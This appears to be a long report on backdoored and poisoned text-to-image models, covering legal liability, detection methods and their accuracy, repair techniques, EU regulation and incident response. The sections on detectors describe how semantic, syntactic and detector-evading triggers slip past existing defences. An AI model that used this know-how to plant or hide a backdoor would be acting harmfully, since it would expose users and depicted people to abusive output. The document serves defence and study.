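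Getty's victory was narrow. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that the court found infringement only for certain marks and older versions. It found none for two later models because nobody had shown that real users in Britain had received watermarked pictures from them. Getty's separate claim that Stability had harmed the reputation of its marks failed. A similar claim by the sportswear company, whose main complaint would be the association with pornography, could fail too. The company would have a stronger case if people might think it had sponsored the shop's poster.

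The High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) records that in December 2025 the judge refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings. She let Getty appeal on whether a model can itself be an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on. That appeal went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal won't decide who is responsible for an unwanted watermark.

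German courts have been more willing to hold the AI company responsible, even for output that users requested. Mills & Reeve describes a Munich ruling that OpenAI infringed copyright when ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics at users' request. The court held OpenAI responsible, not the users, because very simple prompts were enough to produce the lyrics. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has also suggested that Google could be liable for answers from its Gemini chatbot that infringe copyright. Such opinions don't bind the court, though it often follows them.

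Courts have ruled both for and against AI companies in defamation cases. In 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who got the answer hadn't believed it, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters hadn't shown that the company was negligent. That same year, a Hamburg court treated a false statement that Grok had posted about a campaign group as xAI's own, and issued a provisional order against the company. The teacher's picture appeared as a public advertisement with no warning, which helps her case. But defamation requires a false statement of fact, and viewers who recognised the picture as an AI fake might not have believed anything false about her, so a privacy claim would fit the harm better.

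### Contracts and insurance

For the shop, the contract with the deployer probably matters more than any of these rules. Software terms often promise little and limit compensation to the fees paid over the past year. If the shop pays $30 a month, it might recover $360 for thousands of dollars in lost sales. Consumer and contract law may override an unfair limit, but businesses usually get less protection than consumers. The limit doesn't bind the teacher or the sportswear company, because they never agreed to it. The EU directive also forbids manufacturers from using a contract to exclude their liability to people injured by a defective product.

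The deployer has a similar problem with its own suppliers. Developers usually release open models without any warranty. According to the High Court, CompVis also advised against using Stable Diffusion's weights in products without extra safety measures. Such advice helps the developer by showing that it gave a warning and that the deployer should have known the risk. If the deployer used a free adapter from an anonymous author, it may have nobody it can realistically sue.

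Some large AI companies offer their customers an indemnity, a promise to cover their costs if someone sues over the output. It commonly covers copyright and other intellectual property claims, and often excludes pictures from a model that the customer has modified or combined with somebody else's files. An indemnity like that might not cover the teacher's privacy claim, and the deployer could lose any cover it had by adding a stranger's adapter.

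A deployer with enough bargaining power can ask for more. Penningtons Manches Cooper recommends rights to audit the supplier and deadlines for reporting incidents. It also advises companies to record where each dataset came from. That record could show which supplier's pictures contained the poison, which would make a claim against that supplier much easier to prove.

Insurance may not cover the harm. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. A small deployer whose policy included this exclusion would have to pay the teacher itself. If it went bankrupt, she would have a strong reason to pursue the base model's developer, even though her case against the developer is weaker.

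### How the claims compare

The table covers the garden shop's case, in which the base model was clean and the adapter contained the backdoor. If the developer had released a poisoned base model, its position would be much closer to the deployer's. The last column is a judgement based on related cases.

| Party | Strongest claim against it | Strongest defence | Degree of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
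| Deployer | From the teacher: negligence, or a defective product in the EU if she has a diagnosed injury. From the shop: breach of contract | It took reasonable care; its contract limits what the shop can recover | Fairly high that it is the main target; moderate that it would have to pay |
| Developer | From the teacher: failure to warn about unsafe adapters | Its model was sound, and someone else added the backdoor | Fairly high that it would escape |
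| Adapter author | From the teacher: negligent use of unchecked pictures, or deliberate harm if the author planted the backdoor | The author didn't know and gave the file away | Low on the law; high that there would be little money to collect |
| Hosting platform | From the teacher: leaving the file up after a clear warning | It only stored someone else's file | Fairly high that it would escape, unless it also ran the adapter |
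| Shop | From the teacher: using her likeness in an advertisement | It asked for an ordinary picture and didn't know what the tool had posted | Low, because the rules differ between states and countries |

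## Can a safety team find a backdoor?

In the garden shop's case, the deployer's best defence was that it had taken reasonable care. The strength of that defence depends partly on what the deployer could have found. The developer of a base model can inspect the training data, the weights, users' prompts and the pictures, but a company that buys pictures through another firm's online service sees only its own prompts and the results. Most published detectors check whether a particular prompt contains a trigger, so they find nothing until somebody types one and cannot certify that a model is clean.

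### Training data

A reviewer who checks one picture at a time can judge whether it is acceptable and whether it fits its caption. A photograph of a hiker with a small logo on her backpack passes both checks, because real backpacks have logos. This helps explain why human reviewers rejected only about 1% of the pictures that Jang and colleagues had doctored. The evidence of tampering is that the same logo also appears on a mug, a surfboard and a shop window in otherwise unrelated pictures.

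A team can spot a logo repeated across unrelated pictures only by comparing the pictures with one another. A program can cut each picture into overlapping pieces, convert each piece to a vector with an image-recognition model, and group the pieces whose vectors nearly match. Groups of sky or grass are normal, but a tight group of nearly identical marks from hundreds of unrelated scenes is suspicious, and a person can review a sample of it in minutes. The team may then find a trigger in the captions. Suppose 500 pictures in a set of 10,000 contain the logo. If nearly all of their captions include the same stock phrase, and few of the other 9,500 captions do, the phrase is probably the trigger.

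Checking every pair of pictures takes about 50 million comparisons for a set of 10,000, which is easy for a computer, but about 12 billion billion for a set of 5 billion. Faster search methods skip most of those comparisons, but the team would still have to sort through a huge number of innocent repeats, such as real brands, flags and watermarks. The method therefore suits a fine-tuning set much better than a crawl of the web.

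Slanted pictures are harder to find because they contain no repeated mark. Each bald president in a red tie can have a different face, tie and desk. A team could have a vision-language model list the details in every picture, then test whether any detail is unusually common with a particular pair of caption words. But 1,000 common words make 499,500 pairs, so a test that wrongly flagged one pair in 1,000 would flag about 500 pairs for each detail, even in a clean dataset. Someone would then have to decide which flagged pairs reflected an attack and which reflected ordinary bias.

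No check of the data can find a backdoor that somebody planted by editing the weights.

### Attention patterns

A team with access to the weights can inspect how the model processes each prompt. T2IShield, a 2024 detector, uses cross-attention to map which parts of the picture each word influences. The maps for "dog" and "umbrella" normally differ, but if a trigger determines the whole picture, the maps for all the words start to look alike.

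T2IShield collects the maps during the denoising steps and measures how similar they are. One version reduces the maps to a single number and compares it with a threshold, while a more detailed version measures how the maps vary together (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*).

Lin and colleagues saw a weakness in the method when they ran nine attacks and four defences for their benchmark, BackdoorDM. The maps became alike when the payload was a fixed image that ignored the prompt, but stayed distinct when EvilEdit replaced only one object in the picture.

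UFID, another early detector, needs no access to the weights. It generates four pictures from altered versions of a prompt and flags the prompt if the pictures are too similar. This method also works best when the payload fills the picture, because a backdoor that only swaps a dog for a cat leaves the rest of the picture free to vary.

### Changes in neuron activation

NaviT2I tests the words one at a time. Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, describe a procedure that works like this for the prompt "a dog on a red sofa":

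1. Ignore words such as "a" and "on", which are too common to make useful triggers.
2. Make three copies of the prompt, each with one of the words "dog", "red" and "sofa" blanked out.
3. Run only the first denoising step for the original and each copy, from the same starting noise, and record the output of the neurons in each layer.
4. For each word, divide the change in the neurons' output by the change in the prompt's text vectors.
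5. Divide the highest result by the average of the more ordinary ones, and flag the prompt if the answer is unusually high compared with those for clean prompts.

The division in step 4 matters because blanking out "dog" changes the prompt's meaning a lot, so the neurons' output should change too. A trigger stands out because it changes that output far more than expected from its effect on the text vectors.

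The first step is usually enough because early steps settle the main contents of a picture. The researchers showed this by switching from the triggered prompt to a clean one partway through. The model still produced the payload, even when the clean prompt was used for more of the steps.

NaviT2I, T2IShield and UFID were tested against eight attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 1,000 prompts for each attack, half of them with the trigger. NaviT2I correctly judged whether a prompt contained the trigger 89.3% of the time on average, compared with 67.6% for the better version of T2IShield and 59.0% for UFID. Guessing would score 50%. NaviT2I did worst on EvilEdit, at 71.7%.

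NaviT2I was also faster. A typical prompt had six words to test, so NaviT2I needed seven denoising passes and took 1.24 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Longer prompts take more time. T2IShield took 7.4 seconds because it follows all 50 steps, and UFID took 33 seconds. At 1.24 seconds per prompt, a service that received 10 million prompts a day would need about 144 of these cards to run NaviT2I constantly.

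### Jumps between denoising steps

Some backdoors have little effect on the first denoising step. *Backdoor Sentinel* presents TNC-Detect, a detector that compares the noise the model predicts at each step with its prediction at the previous step. These predictions normally change smoothly, but a trigger can make them jump. The detector learns the normal range for each step from 500 clean prompts.

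An outside auditor could use this method without seeing the weights if the company shared its records of the noise predictions. The method needs about eight of the 50 steps on average, and the model performs those steps anyway to make a picture. Across five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it was 86.1% accurate, compared with 75.1% for NaviT2I. The difference was largest for a backdoor planted by teaching the model a new subject from a few pictures. NaviT2I scored 52.7% on that backdoor, close to guessing, because most of the disturbance came in the middle of the process or later.

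Many image generators let people choose how closely the picture should follow the prompt, and changing that setting also changes the noise the model predicts. TNC-Detect's accuracy fell sharply when its clean baseline came from a different setting, so a company would need a separate baseline for each one.

### Cross-attention scaling

The detector that Li, Li and colleagues published in April 2026, called SET, disturbs the model on purpose. Cross-attention gives every word a score at each location in the picture, then turns the scores into shares of influence. SET multiplies the scores by a factor λ before that conversion:

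share of a word = exp(λ × its score) / sum of exp(λ × score) over all words

With λ = 1, the model behaves normally. If a prompt had only two words, with scores of 2 and 1, the first word would have 73% of the influence and the second 27%. At λ = 0.2 the split would be 55% to 45%, and at λ = 7 the first word would have 99.9%.

SET tries five values of λ, from 0.2 to 20, during the first five denoising steps and measures how far the output of the attention layers moves from normal. A backdoor changes how words affect the picture, so a triggered prompt should produce a larger or smaller shift than a clean one, depending on the attack. SET therefore learns the usual pattern from 1,000 clean prompts and flags any prompt that falls too far from it.

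The researchers support this with a proof that, when λ is close to 1, the average movement is roughly a constant times (λ − 1)². If clean and triggered prompts have different constants, the method can separate their averages. But the proof assumes that the constants differ, and a factor of 20 is far from 1, so the experiments are better evidence than the theory.

In tests of five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SET was 84.8% accurate on average, compared with 77.6% for NaviT2I. SET's accuracy depended heavily on its settings. It fell to 62.1% with 1,200 clean prompts instead of 1,000, and to 63.7% with 800. It also fell to 57.2% when SET used the first three denoising steps instead of the first five, and to 71.6% when it used the first seven. A real safety team has no examples of the attack to tune its settings on, so it might do much worse than 84.8%.

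The paper gives no running time. If each of the five factors needs its own five-step run, SET adds 25 steps, about half the work of generating an image in 50 steps.

### Departures from normal denoising

In September 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues published *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, which describes a detector called NDDL. At each step, NDDL summarises the model's state using the model's attention, the unfinished picture and the predicted noise. A small network trained only on clean prompts then predicts how the summary will change at the next step. NDDL averages the prediction errors over short runs of steps and flags the prompt if the highest average is unusually large.

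Suppose the network's error on a normal step is never more than η, and a trigger pushes the model off its normal course by δ. The error on the triggered step is then at least δ − η, so it is certain to exceed any normal error only if δ is more than 2η. A backdoor that disturbs each step only slightly might therefore go unnoticed.

NDDL was 96.8% to 99% accurate on five attacks against Stable Diffusion 1.5, including the poisoned adapters that turned cars into cats, and 97.2% to 98.7% accurate on the larger Stable Diffusion XL. It can also locate the trigger by replacing each word in the prompt with a bland one, such as "the" or "with", and checking whether the errors shrink. It identified the whole trigger in 98.8% of cases when the trigger was a single word and 89.2% when it was a sentence.

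The paper doesn't report a running time either. The signal was clearest between steps 16 and 30, so the model would have to be more than halfway through generating a picture before NDDL could produce its best result.

### Can we trust the accuracy figures?

The first three rows of the table below come from Zhai, Li and colleagues, and the others come from the papers that introduced each detector. The step counts for SET and NDDL are estimates.

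| Detector | Tested on | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy | Denoising steps per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield (better version) | 8 attacks, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.6% | 50.8% | 50 |
| UFID | 8 attacks, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 59.0% | 45.2% | 200 |
| NaviT2I | 8 attacks, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 89.3% | 71.7% | about 7 |
| TNC-Detect | 5 attacks, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 86.1% | 74.4% | about 8 |
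| SET | 5 attacks, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 84.8% | 64.9% | about 30 |
| NDDL | 5 attacks, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 98.1% | 96.8% | about 30 |

NDDL looks far better than the rest, but its test seems to have been easier. All four papers that introduced these newer detectors also tested the older ones against EvilEdit, and their results differed greatly.

| Accuracy against EvilEdit, measured by | T2IShield | UFID | NaviT2I |
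|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai, Li and colleagues | 50.8% | 47.2% | 71.7% |
| *Backdoor Sentinel* | 49.1% | 54.2% | 63.4% |
| Li, Li and colleagues | 49.7% | 51.8% | 61.2% |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | 85.3% | 62.5% | 94.8% |

T2IShield was no better than guessing in three of the papers and 85.3% accurate in the fourth. That paper used a slightly newer version of Stable Diffusion and prompts from a different collection, but it isn't clear whether either explains the gap. NDDL may still be the best of these detectors, since it beat NaviT2I under the same conditions, but its 98.1% isn't comparable with the other papers' figures. BackdoorDM addresses this by running everything under the same conditions, but it predates the three detectors from 2026.

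### False alarms

Accuracy on a test where half the prompts contain a trigger is a poor guide to real use, where almost none do. The main results don't give false alarm rates, but we can estimate or bound them. NaviT2I flags scores more than 1.2 standard deviations above the average for clean prompts. If those scores follow a bell curve, it flags about 11.5% of clean prompts. NDDL was 99% accurate on its easiest attack and 96.8% accurate on its hardest, so it flagged at most 2% of the clean prompts in the first test and 6.4% in the second.

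Suppose a better detector catches 95% of triggered prompts and flags only 1% of clean ones. If a service receives 10 million prompts in a day and 10 contain the trigger, the detector raises 9 or 10 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 10,500 is real. On a test with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be right. For half the alarms to be real at this service, the detector could flag only about one in a million clean prompts.

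A company that blocked every flagged prompt would refuse 100,000 harmless requests a day. It could instead look for patterns among the alarms. False alarms would probably involve many different words, whereas the real ones would all involve the same trigger. A meaningless string would stand out if it appeared in 10 prompts and the detector flagged nearly all of them. A common trigger word would be harder to spot, because many false alarms would involve common words too.

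### Triggers that detectors miss

A trigger can be a meaning rather than a particular word. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is a combination of a subject, an action, an object and a place, in any wording. If the scene were a child feeding ducks in a park, the payload would also appear when someone asked for ducks taking bread from a little girl's hand beside a park pond.

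The attacker edits the cross-attention weights so that several wordings of the scene have the same effect as a prompt for the payload. To avoid accidental activation, the attacker also trains the model to respond normally to fragments of the scene, such as a child feeding ducks without mention of a park. The payload contains several related objects instead of one, which keeps the attention maps from becoming alike.

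The attack succeeded every time in the researchers' tests, and T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I detected between 2% and 25.8% of the triggered prompts. NaviT2I blanks out one word at a time, which works poorly against this attack because no single word is the trigger. The paper doesn't report results for TNC-Detect, SET or NDDL. NDDL might do better because it looks for unusual denoising instead of an unusual word, but the five attacks in its own tests all used a fixed character, word or phrase.

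The attacker needs control of the weights, so an outsider couldn't do this by posting pictures online. A detailed scene is also a poor trigger for reaching strangers, since few people would happen to request it. It would suit someone who wanted to misuse the model, because each request would look like an innocent description and the company couldn't block it with a list of banned words.

Sentence structure can also be a trigger. SET was only 64.9% accurate on one such attack, and none of the older detectors did better than 52.1%.

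Attackers can also train a backdoor to avoid a particular detector. *Backdoor Sentinel* tested an attack that kept the noise predictions smooth from step to step. More smoothing made the backdoor harder to detect but also made all the model's pictures worse, which would make people less likely to use it. Zhai, Li and colleagues tried using a biblical writing style as the trigger. That attack succeeded only 28.5% of the time and activated by accident on 16.3% of ordinary prompts. Some ways of hiding a backdoor therefore weaken the attack or degrade the model's pictures, though another attacker may find a way with smaller drawbacks.

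### Finished pictures

A classifier for nudity or gore works whatever the trigger is, so it is a more dependable defence against obscene payloads than any of the prompt detectors. It can't catch a plausible logo on a backpack or a president in a red tie, because such pictures don't break any rules.

A team can detect those payloads only by counting them across many pictures, which is easy if it already suspects the right trigger words. In Naseh and colleagues' attack, for example, the payload was a bald president, who appeared in 64.6% of the tampered model's pictures and 12.0% of the untampered model's. If a team made 20 pictures from varied prompts containing both trigger words, and flagged the model when eight or more showed the payload, it would flag the tampered model about 99% of the time and the untampered one about once in 700 tests.

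Without a suspect pair of words, the team would have to find the trigger by chance. If a trigger appears in a share *p* of prompts, the probability that at least one of *n* random test prompts contains it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 10,000 random test prompts, the chance of including the trigger at least once is about 63% if it appears in one prompt in 10,000, but only 1% if it appears in one in a million. The words "president" and "writing" occur together in about 2.5 captions per million in LAION-400M. If the pair were equally common in prompts, 10,000 tests would have a 2.5% chance of including it, and the team would need about 1.2 million tests for a 95% chance. At 7 seconds a picture, that would take one graphics card more than three months. The team would then have to notice one odd picture among more than a million. Random testing would almost certainly never find a trigger that is a meaningless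 secret string.

### Removing a backdoor

Once a team has found a prompt that produces the payload, it can try to repair the model. Many repair methods edit the weights so that the trigger loses its effect. One of them, UCE, gives the trigger's words the same effect as an empty prompt, so the team has to know those words.

Pruning deletes the neurons that respond much more strongly to triggered inputs than to clean ones. Lin and colleagues found that a few neurons clearly stood out in a small model that takes no text prompts. In a backdoored version of Stable Diffusion, this difference in response varied less between neurons, so it would be harder to decide which to delete.

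Fine-tuning trains the model to respond normally to the trigger. *Backdoor Sentinel* does this with a method called TNC-Detox, which starts from one prompt that a detector has flagged. A language model writes 100 longer versions of the prompt, keeping all the original words so that the trigger stays in even if nobody knows what it is. A clean model and the tampered one generate images from these prompts. The tampered model is then trained to denoise the clean model's images correctly, and to make different noise predictions for those images than for its own. This training covers only the part of the denoising process where the detector found a disturbance, and takes about three minutes on a powerful graphics card.

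The table shows average results for four attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The FID score compares pictures from ordinary prompts with those from a clean model, and lower is better. REFACT is another editing tool.

| Repair | Attack success rate | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 42.9 |
| REFACT | 48.5% | 43.0 |
| UCE | 23.2% | 90.2 |
| TNC-Detox | 1.5% | 42.4 |

These results show why a team has to check both the attack's success rate and the FID score. UCE reduced EvilEdit's success rate from 46.8% to 0.6%, but FID rose from 36 to 112, so the repaired model drew ordinary prompts much worse. BackdoorDM reports a similar problem with two other defences. T2IShield's repair method raised FID by 36 points, from about 29, when used against a fixed-image payload. Rewording users' prompts to disrupt the trigger raised it by 110 points.

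TNC-Detox needs a clean model that can draw the flagged prompt. The company could switch to that model instead, and the main reason not to would be to keep a style or subject that only the tampered model had learned.

A repair can also look more complete than it is. If a team makes 1,000 pictures with the trigger and sees no payload, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The test prompts should also include variations on the trigger. The researchers put up to five copies of the trigger in one prompt, and at most about 0.1% of the pictures showed the payload. But testing a known trigger can't rule out a second backdoor with a different trigger. Further training on clean pictures alone is less reliable, since it only weakened the backdoors of Naseh and colleagues.

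### Newer and commercial models

Most of these results come from versions of Stable Diffusion first released in 2022. Newer models often use a transformer for denoising, and T2IShield can't run on them without changes because it reads attention maps from the older kind of network. NaviT2I can run on them, but its results are mixed. Zhai, Li and colleagues found it 88.7% accurate on one attack against Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 74.3% accurate on another. In *Backdoor Sentinel*'s tests on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, NaviT2I did no better than guessing. TNC-Detect scored 76.7% and 85.4% on two versions of an attack on that model, after its developers changed what it measured. NDDL scored 91.2% against one attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 92.3% against one on PixArt-α, another transformer model.

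The general approach therefore seems to carry over to newer diffusion models, with some redesign and lower accuracy. It carries over much less well to generators that build a picture token by token, because they have no denoising steps to monitor. A company could adapt these detectors to its own closed model, but outsiders can't see the model's internal activity and would have to rely on the pictures it produces. The calculations about rare triggers and false alarms apply to every kind of model.

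Newer models may also be harder to attack. Lin and colleagues found that most of the attacks they tried worked less well on Stable Diffusion 2.0 than on 1.5, perhaps because 2.0 was trained on more varied data. This result is weak evidence about a commercial model from 2026.

### What each company can realistically detect

A developer has the best chance of finding a backdoor. It can find a repeated logo in a fine-tuning set, notice when a new version of the model draws the wrong thing for a common word, and search its logs for prompts that often lead to blocked pictures. It would probably miss a bias triggered by an unusual pair of words, or a backdoor that an employee had added to the weights and that only a secret string triggers.

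A deployer that runs an open model on its own computers can catch most obscene payloads by filtering the finished pictures. It can also run a prompt detector, though it would have to treat the alarms as leads to investigate. If it gets its pictures from another company's service, it can still filter them and count suspicious details, but it can't examine the model. In either case, a customer's complaint may be more useful than any detector, because it supplies a prompt that sets off the backdoor, and such prompts are hard to find by random testing.

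A hosting platform has to judge an adapter before anyone has used it, so it has no triggered prompts to examine. It could test each adapter with the 1,000 words most common in prompts. This would probably expose adapters like those that Chen and colleagues tried on Civitai and Liblib, which responded to common words. At 7 seconds a picture, checking one adapter would take about two hours. Checking all 868,069 adapters that people reportedly trained on Civitai in one month would keep about 2,300 graphics cards busy for a month, so a platform might test only popular files.

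That test wouldn't find a secret key. To find one, the platform would have to inspect the weights, and the best detector in the same study was at most 84% accurate. If it wrongly flagged 16% of clean adapters, the platform would have about 139,000 false alarms a month to investigate.

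## What should developers and platforms do before and after one is found?

No law requires every developer of an image generator to check it for backdoors. The EU's AI Act names data poisoning as a danger, but that part covers few image generators and won't apply until the end of 2027. Most companies therefore have to decide for themselves how to prepare. The most valuable preparation is probably to keep copies of old models and records of which model files produced which pictures, since nobody can create those after an attack.

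### The EU's rules on poisoning

Article 15 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. The text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, calls for measures, where appropriate, against tampering with training data and with "pre-trained components used in training". This wording fits poisoned image collections and poisoned base models. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. The category includes, for example, certain systems for hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and safety parts of regulated products, but an app that draws posters is in none of these groups.

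Article 15 could still affect some image generators indirectly. Lu and colleagues showed that a poisoned generator can pass a backdoor to a classifier trained on its pictures. A company that used generated pictures to train a high-risk medical classifier would have to consider that danger. Amendments passed in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

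Other rules depend on how much computation was used to train a model. A text-to-image model normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Above 10²⁵, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", though the Commission can also designate smaller models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, developers of systemic-risk models must test them against attacks, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The article doesn't mention poisoning, although protecting a model should include stopping an employee from secretly replacing its weights. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55.

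These thresholds are high for an image generator like Stable Diffusion. Training version 1.4 took 150,000 hours of A100 graphics card time, according to its model card. If the cards ran at 30% of their top speed, that was about 5 × 10²² operations, which is half the general-purpose threshold and 1/200 of the systemic-risk threshold. An image generator built into a large model like Gemini could be well above both.

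People who fine-tune a general-purpose model take on its developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model just over the threshold of 10²³ operations, that much computing would take one A100 about 11 years, while the poisoned adapters that Chen and colleagues made took at most 25 minutes.

Most standalone image generators therefore probably fall under neither article, and ordinary adapters almost certainly don't. Developers of general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold still have lighter duties. They must tell companies that build on their models where the training data came from and how they selected it, which could help those companies trace poison. But developers who release their models under a genuinely free licence are exempt from that duty, and hobbyists adapt those models most often.

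### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The July amendments also banned nudification tools from 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems that generate child abuse material, or realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text.

Under the AI Act, a "provider" is the company that puts a system on the market, and a "deployer" is a business that uses it. In the garden shop's case, the design-tool company would be the provider and the shop the deployer, so the Act's terms differ from those used elsewhere in this report.

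If a system isn't intended for such pictures, the ban applies to its provider only if the pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse that people report. A working backdoor is reproducible by design. Before anyone finds it, the provider could argue that it wasn't foreseeable. That argument would be much weaker after the first complaint, so ignoring the shop's complaint would be a serious legal risk. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

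The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists data cleaning, output filters and a way to report pictures among the possible safeguards. It adds that the ban on using prohibited systems doesn't cover accidental generation, which would protect a shop that generated a picture by accident.

During the negotiations, AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that providers who take suitable precautions shouldn't be liable when other people misuse their systems, and it was particularly concerned about open-source developers. The final version goes some way towards this, because which corrections count as reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system. It is less clear how the ban applies to someone who shares only an adapter, since an adapter can't generate anything without a base model. The ban doesn't cover hidden logos, slanted pictures, gore or nudes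 of invented adults.

### Hosts, California and the White House

Hosting platforms in the EU have no general duty to search for illegal files. The Digital Services Act requires them to let people report illegal content, to handle reports promptly and to give uploaders reasons for removals. This system suits an adapter that makes child abuse images, but one that draws an unwanted logo may not be illegal. Hosts don't lose their legal protection merely by checking files voluntarily, so they have no good legal reason to avoid it. The AI Act leaves the rules on hosts' liability unchanged (Osborne Clarke, 2026), but it can apply to a host as a provider if the host also runs the adapters in its own online generator.

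California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the law, these incidents mainly involve deaths, injuries or catastrophic risks, so developers wouldn't have to report that a model had generated an obscene poster.

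Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under the White House's voluntary AI accord, Reuters reported that month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January. If the standards cover who can change training data and weights, the auditors could make an insider attack harder. The promise doesn't cover Civitai, Liblib or Hugging Face, where poisoned adapters are a more immediate danger.

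### Voluntary guidance

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on AI. It distinguishes backdoors from poisoning that makes a model worse in general, and reviews known defences and their limits. It also suggests treating third-party models as potentially untrustworthy and designing products to limit the damage such models can do. For an image service, this would mean checking generated images even when the base model has an excellent reputation.

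Two months later, security agencies from the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance on protecting AI data. They recommend recording where data came from, checking hashes and asking suppliers for assurances that their data is clean. They also warn that attackers can buy lapsed web domains, a weakness Carlini and colleagues demonstrated in 2023. Neither document is binding or written specifically for image generators.

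### What a signature proves

Developers can sign a model much as they sign ordinary software. A program calculates the file's hash, and the developer uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the file and whether even a single weight has changed since.

Checking a model's signature would expose a doctored copy of an official model, or a file that an employee had swapped after signing. But a valid signature, like a matching hash, doesn't show that the model behaves well, because the author of a poisoned adapter can sign it too.

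Signed records of how a developer trained the model have a similar weakness. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, describe an attacker who breaks into a developer's training computers and produces a model with a backdoor. The model comes from the right computers, so its signed records are genuine. Outsiders can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and confirming that the result is identical. But training the same model twice gives slightly different weights, because small differences in rounding and timing build up over millions of steps, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

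Cesarano and Monperrus suggest exact checks for the steps that give the same result every time, such as preparing data and converting files. Investigators could then concentrate on the training itself, which would be a much narrower search. But an attacker who controlled the training computers could still escape notice.

Red Hat, a software company, recommended in September 2026 that businesses treat adapters like program code. It advised them to keep approved copies in a private store, identify each by its hash, record its author and training data, sign it, and test it for hostile behaviour before use. Red Hat sells tools for some of this work. Its example was a language-model adapter that secretly sent out confidential data, but the advice applies equally well to image adapters, and most of it costs little. A service that fetches an adapter from a public site every time it starts could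 run a changed file that nobody at the company has approved.

A list of components, often called an AI bill of materials, can record the base model, adapters and datasets in a product. When an adapter is reported to be poisoned, a company with such a list can check within minutes whether it uses that adapter. The lists are less helpful for merged models. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a merged model may have several parents made by different people, but the lists describe individual components without connecting them.

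### What the companies say they do

Developers' published safety measures mostly concern forbidden pictures. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes checks on the request and the finished picture, which would stop many obscene payloads but can't reveal whether the model contains a backdoor. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models, says it filters its training data for sexual content and known child abuse images. This filter could remove obscene poisoned images, but it would keep a harmless-looking picture of a hiker with a logo on her backpack.

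Google's general security guidance, the Secure AI Framework, mentions data poisoning and recommends cleaning data and controlling changes to models. The guidance is written for the whole industry, so customers can't tell from it which checks Google made on a particular image generator.

Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and for code hidden in model files. One of its partners also looks for backdoors built into a model's structure, as opposed to behaviour learned in its weights. Civitai also scans for malware and moderates preview pictures. Chen and colleagues recommend that platforms go further by running each upload in an isolated test environment and tracking which files went into each remix.

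These published measures leave out much of what a customer would need to know after an attack, including how long the company keeps old versions of its weights, how it would find the affected pictures, and whether it would warn everyone who had downloaded a bad file. A company could disclose all three without helping an attacker.

### The first day

Nobody has published a full account of a company dealing with a backdoored image generator, so developers and platforms have to base any plan on what is known about other kinds of attack. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed defences for AI agents, from prevention to recovery. Even in that more active field, researchers had directly tested only 278 of the 660 attack-defence pairings in the review.

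Suppose the garden shop's owner finds the explicit poster and complains to the design-tool company. The company should immediately stop offering the adapter to customers, before it is sure of the cause, because losing one drawing style for a day does little harm. The owner should delete the post but save a private copy, along with the prompt and the time.

An engineer then confirms the problem on a separate computer by running the prompt with and without the adapter, with the same starting noise each time. The test doesn't need hundreds of examples.

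A team that suspects a generator of producing child abuse images should not try to reproduce them, because making a test picture could be a crime. The EU's new ban allows safety testing only where national law provides a defence. In most cases the team should secure the evidence and contact the authorities.

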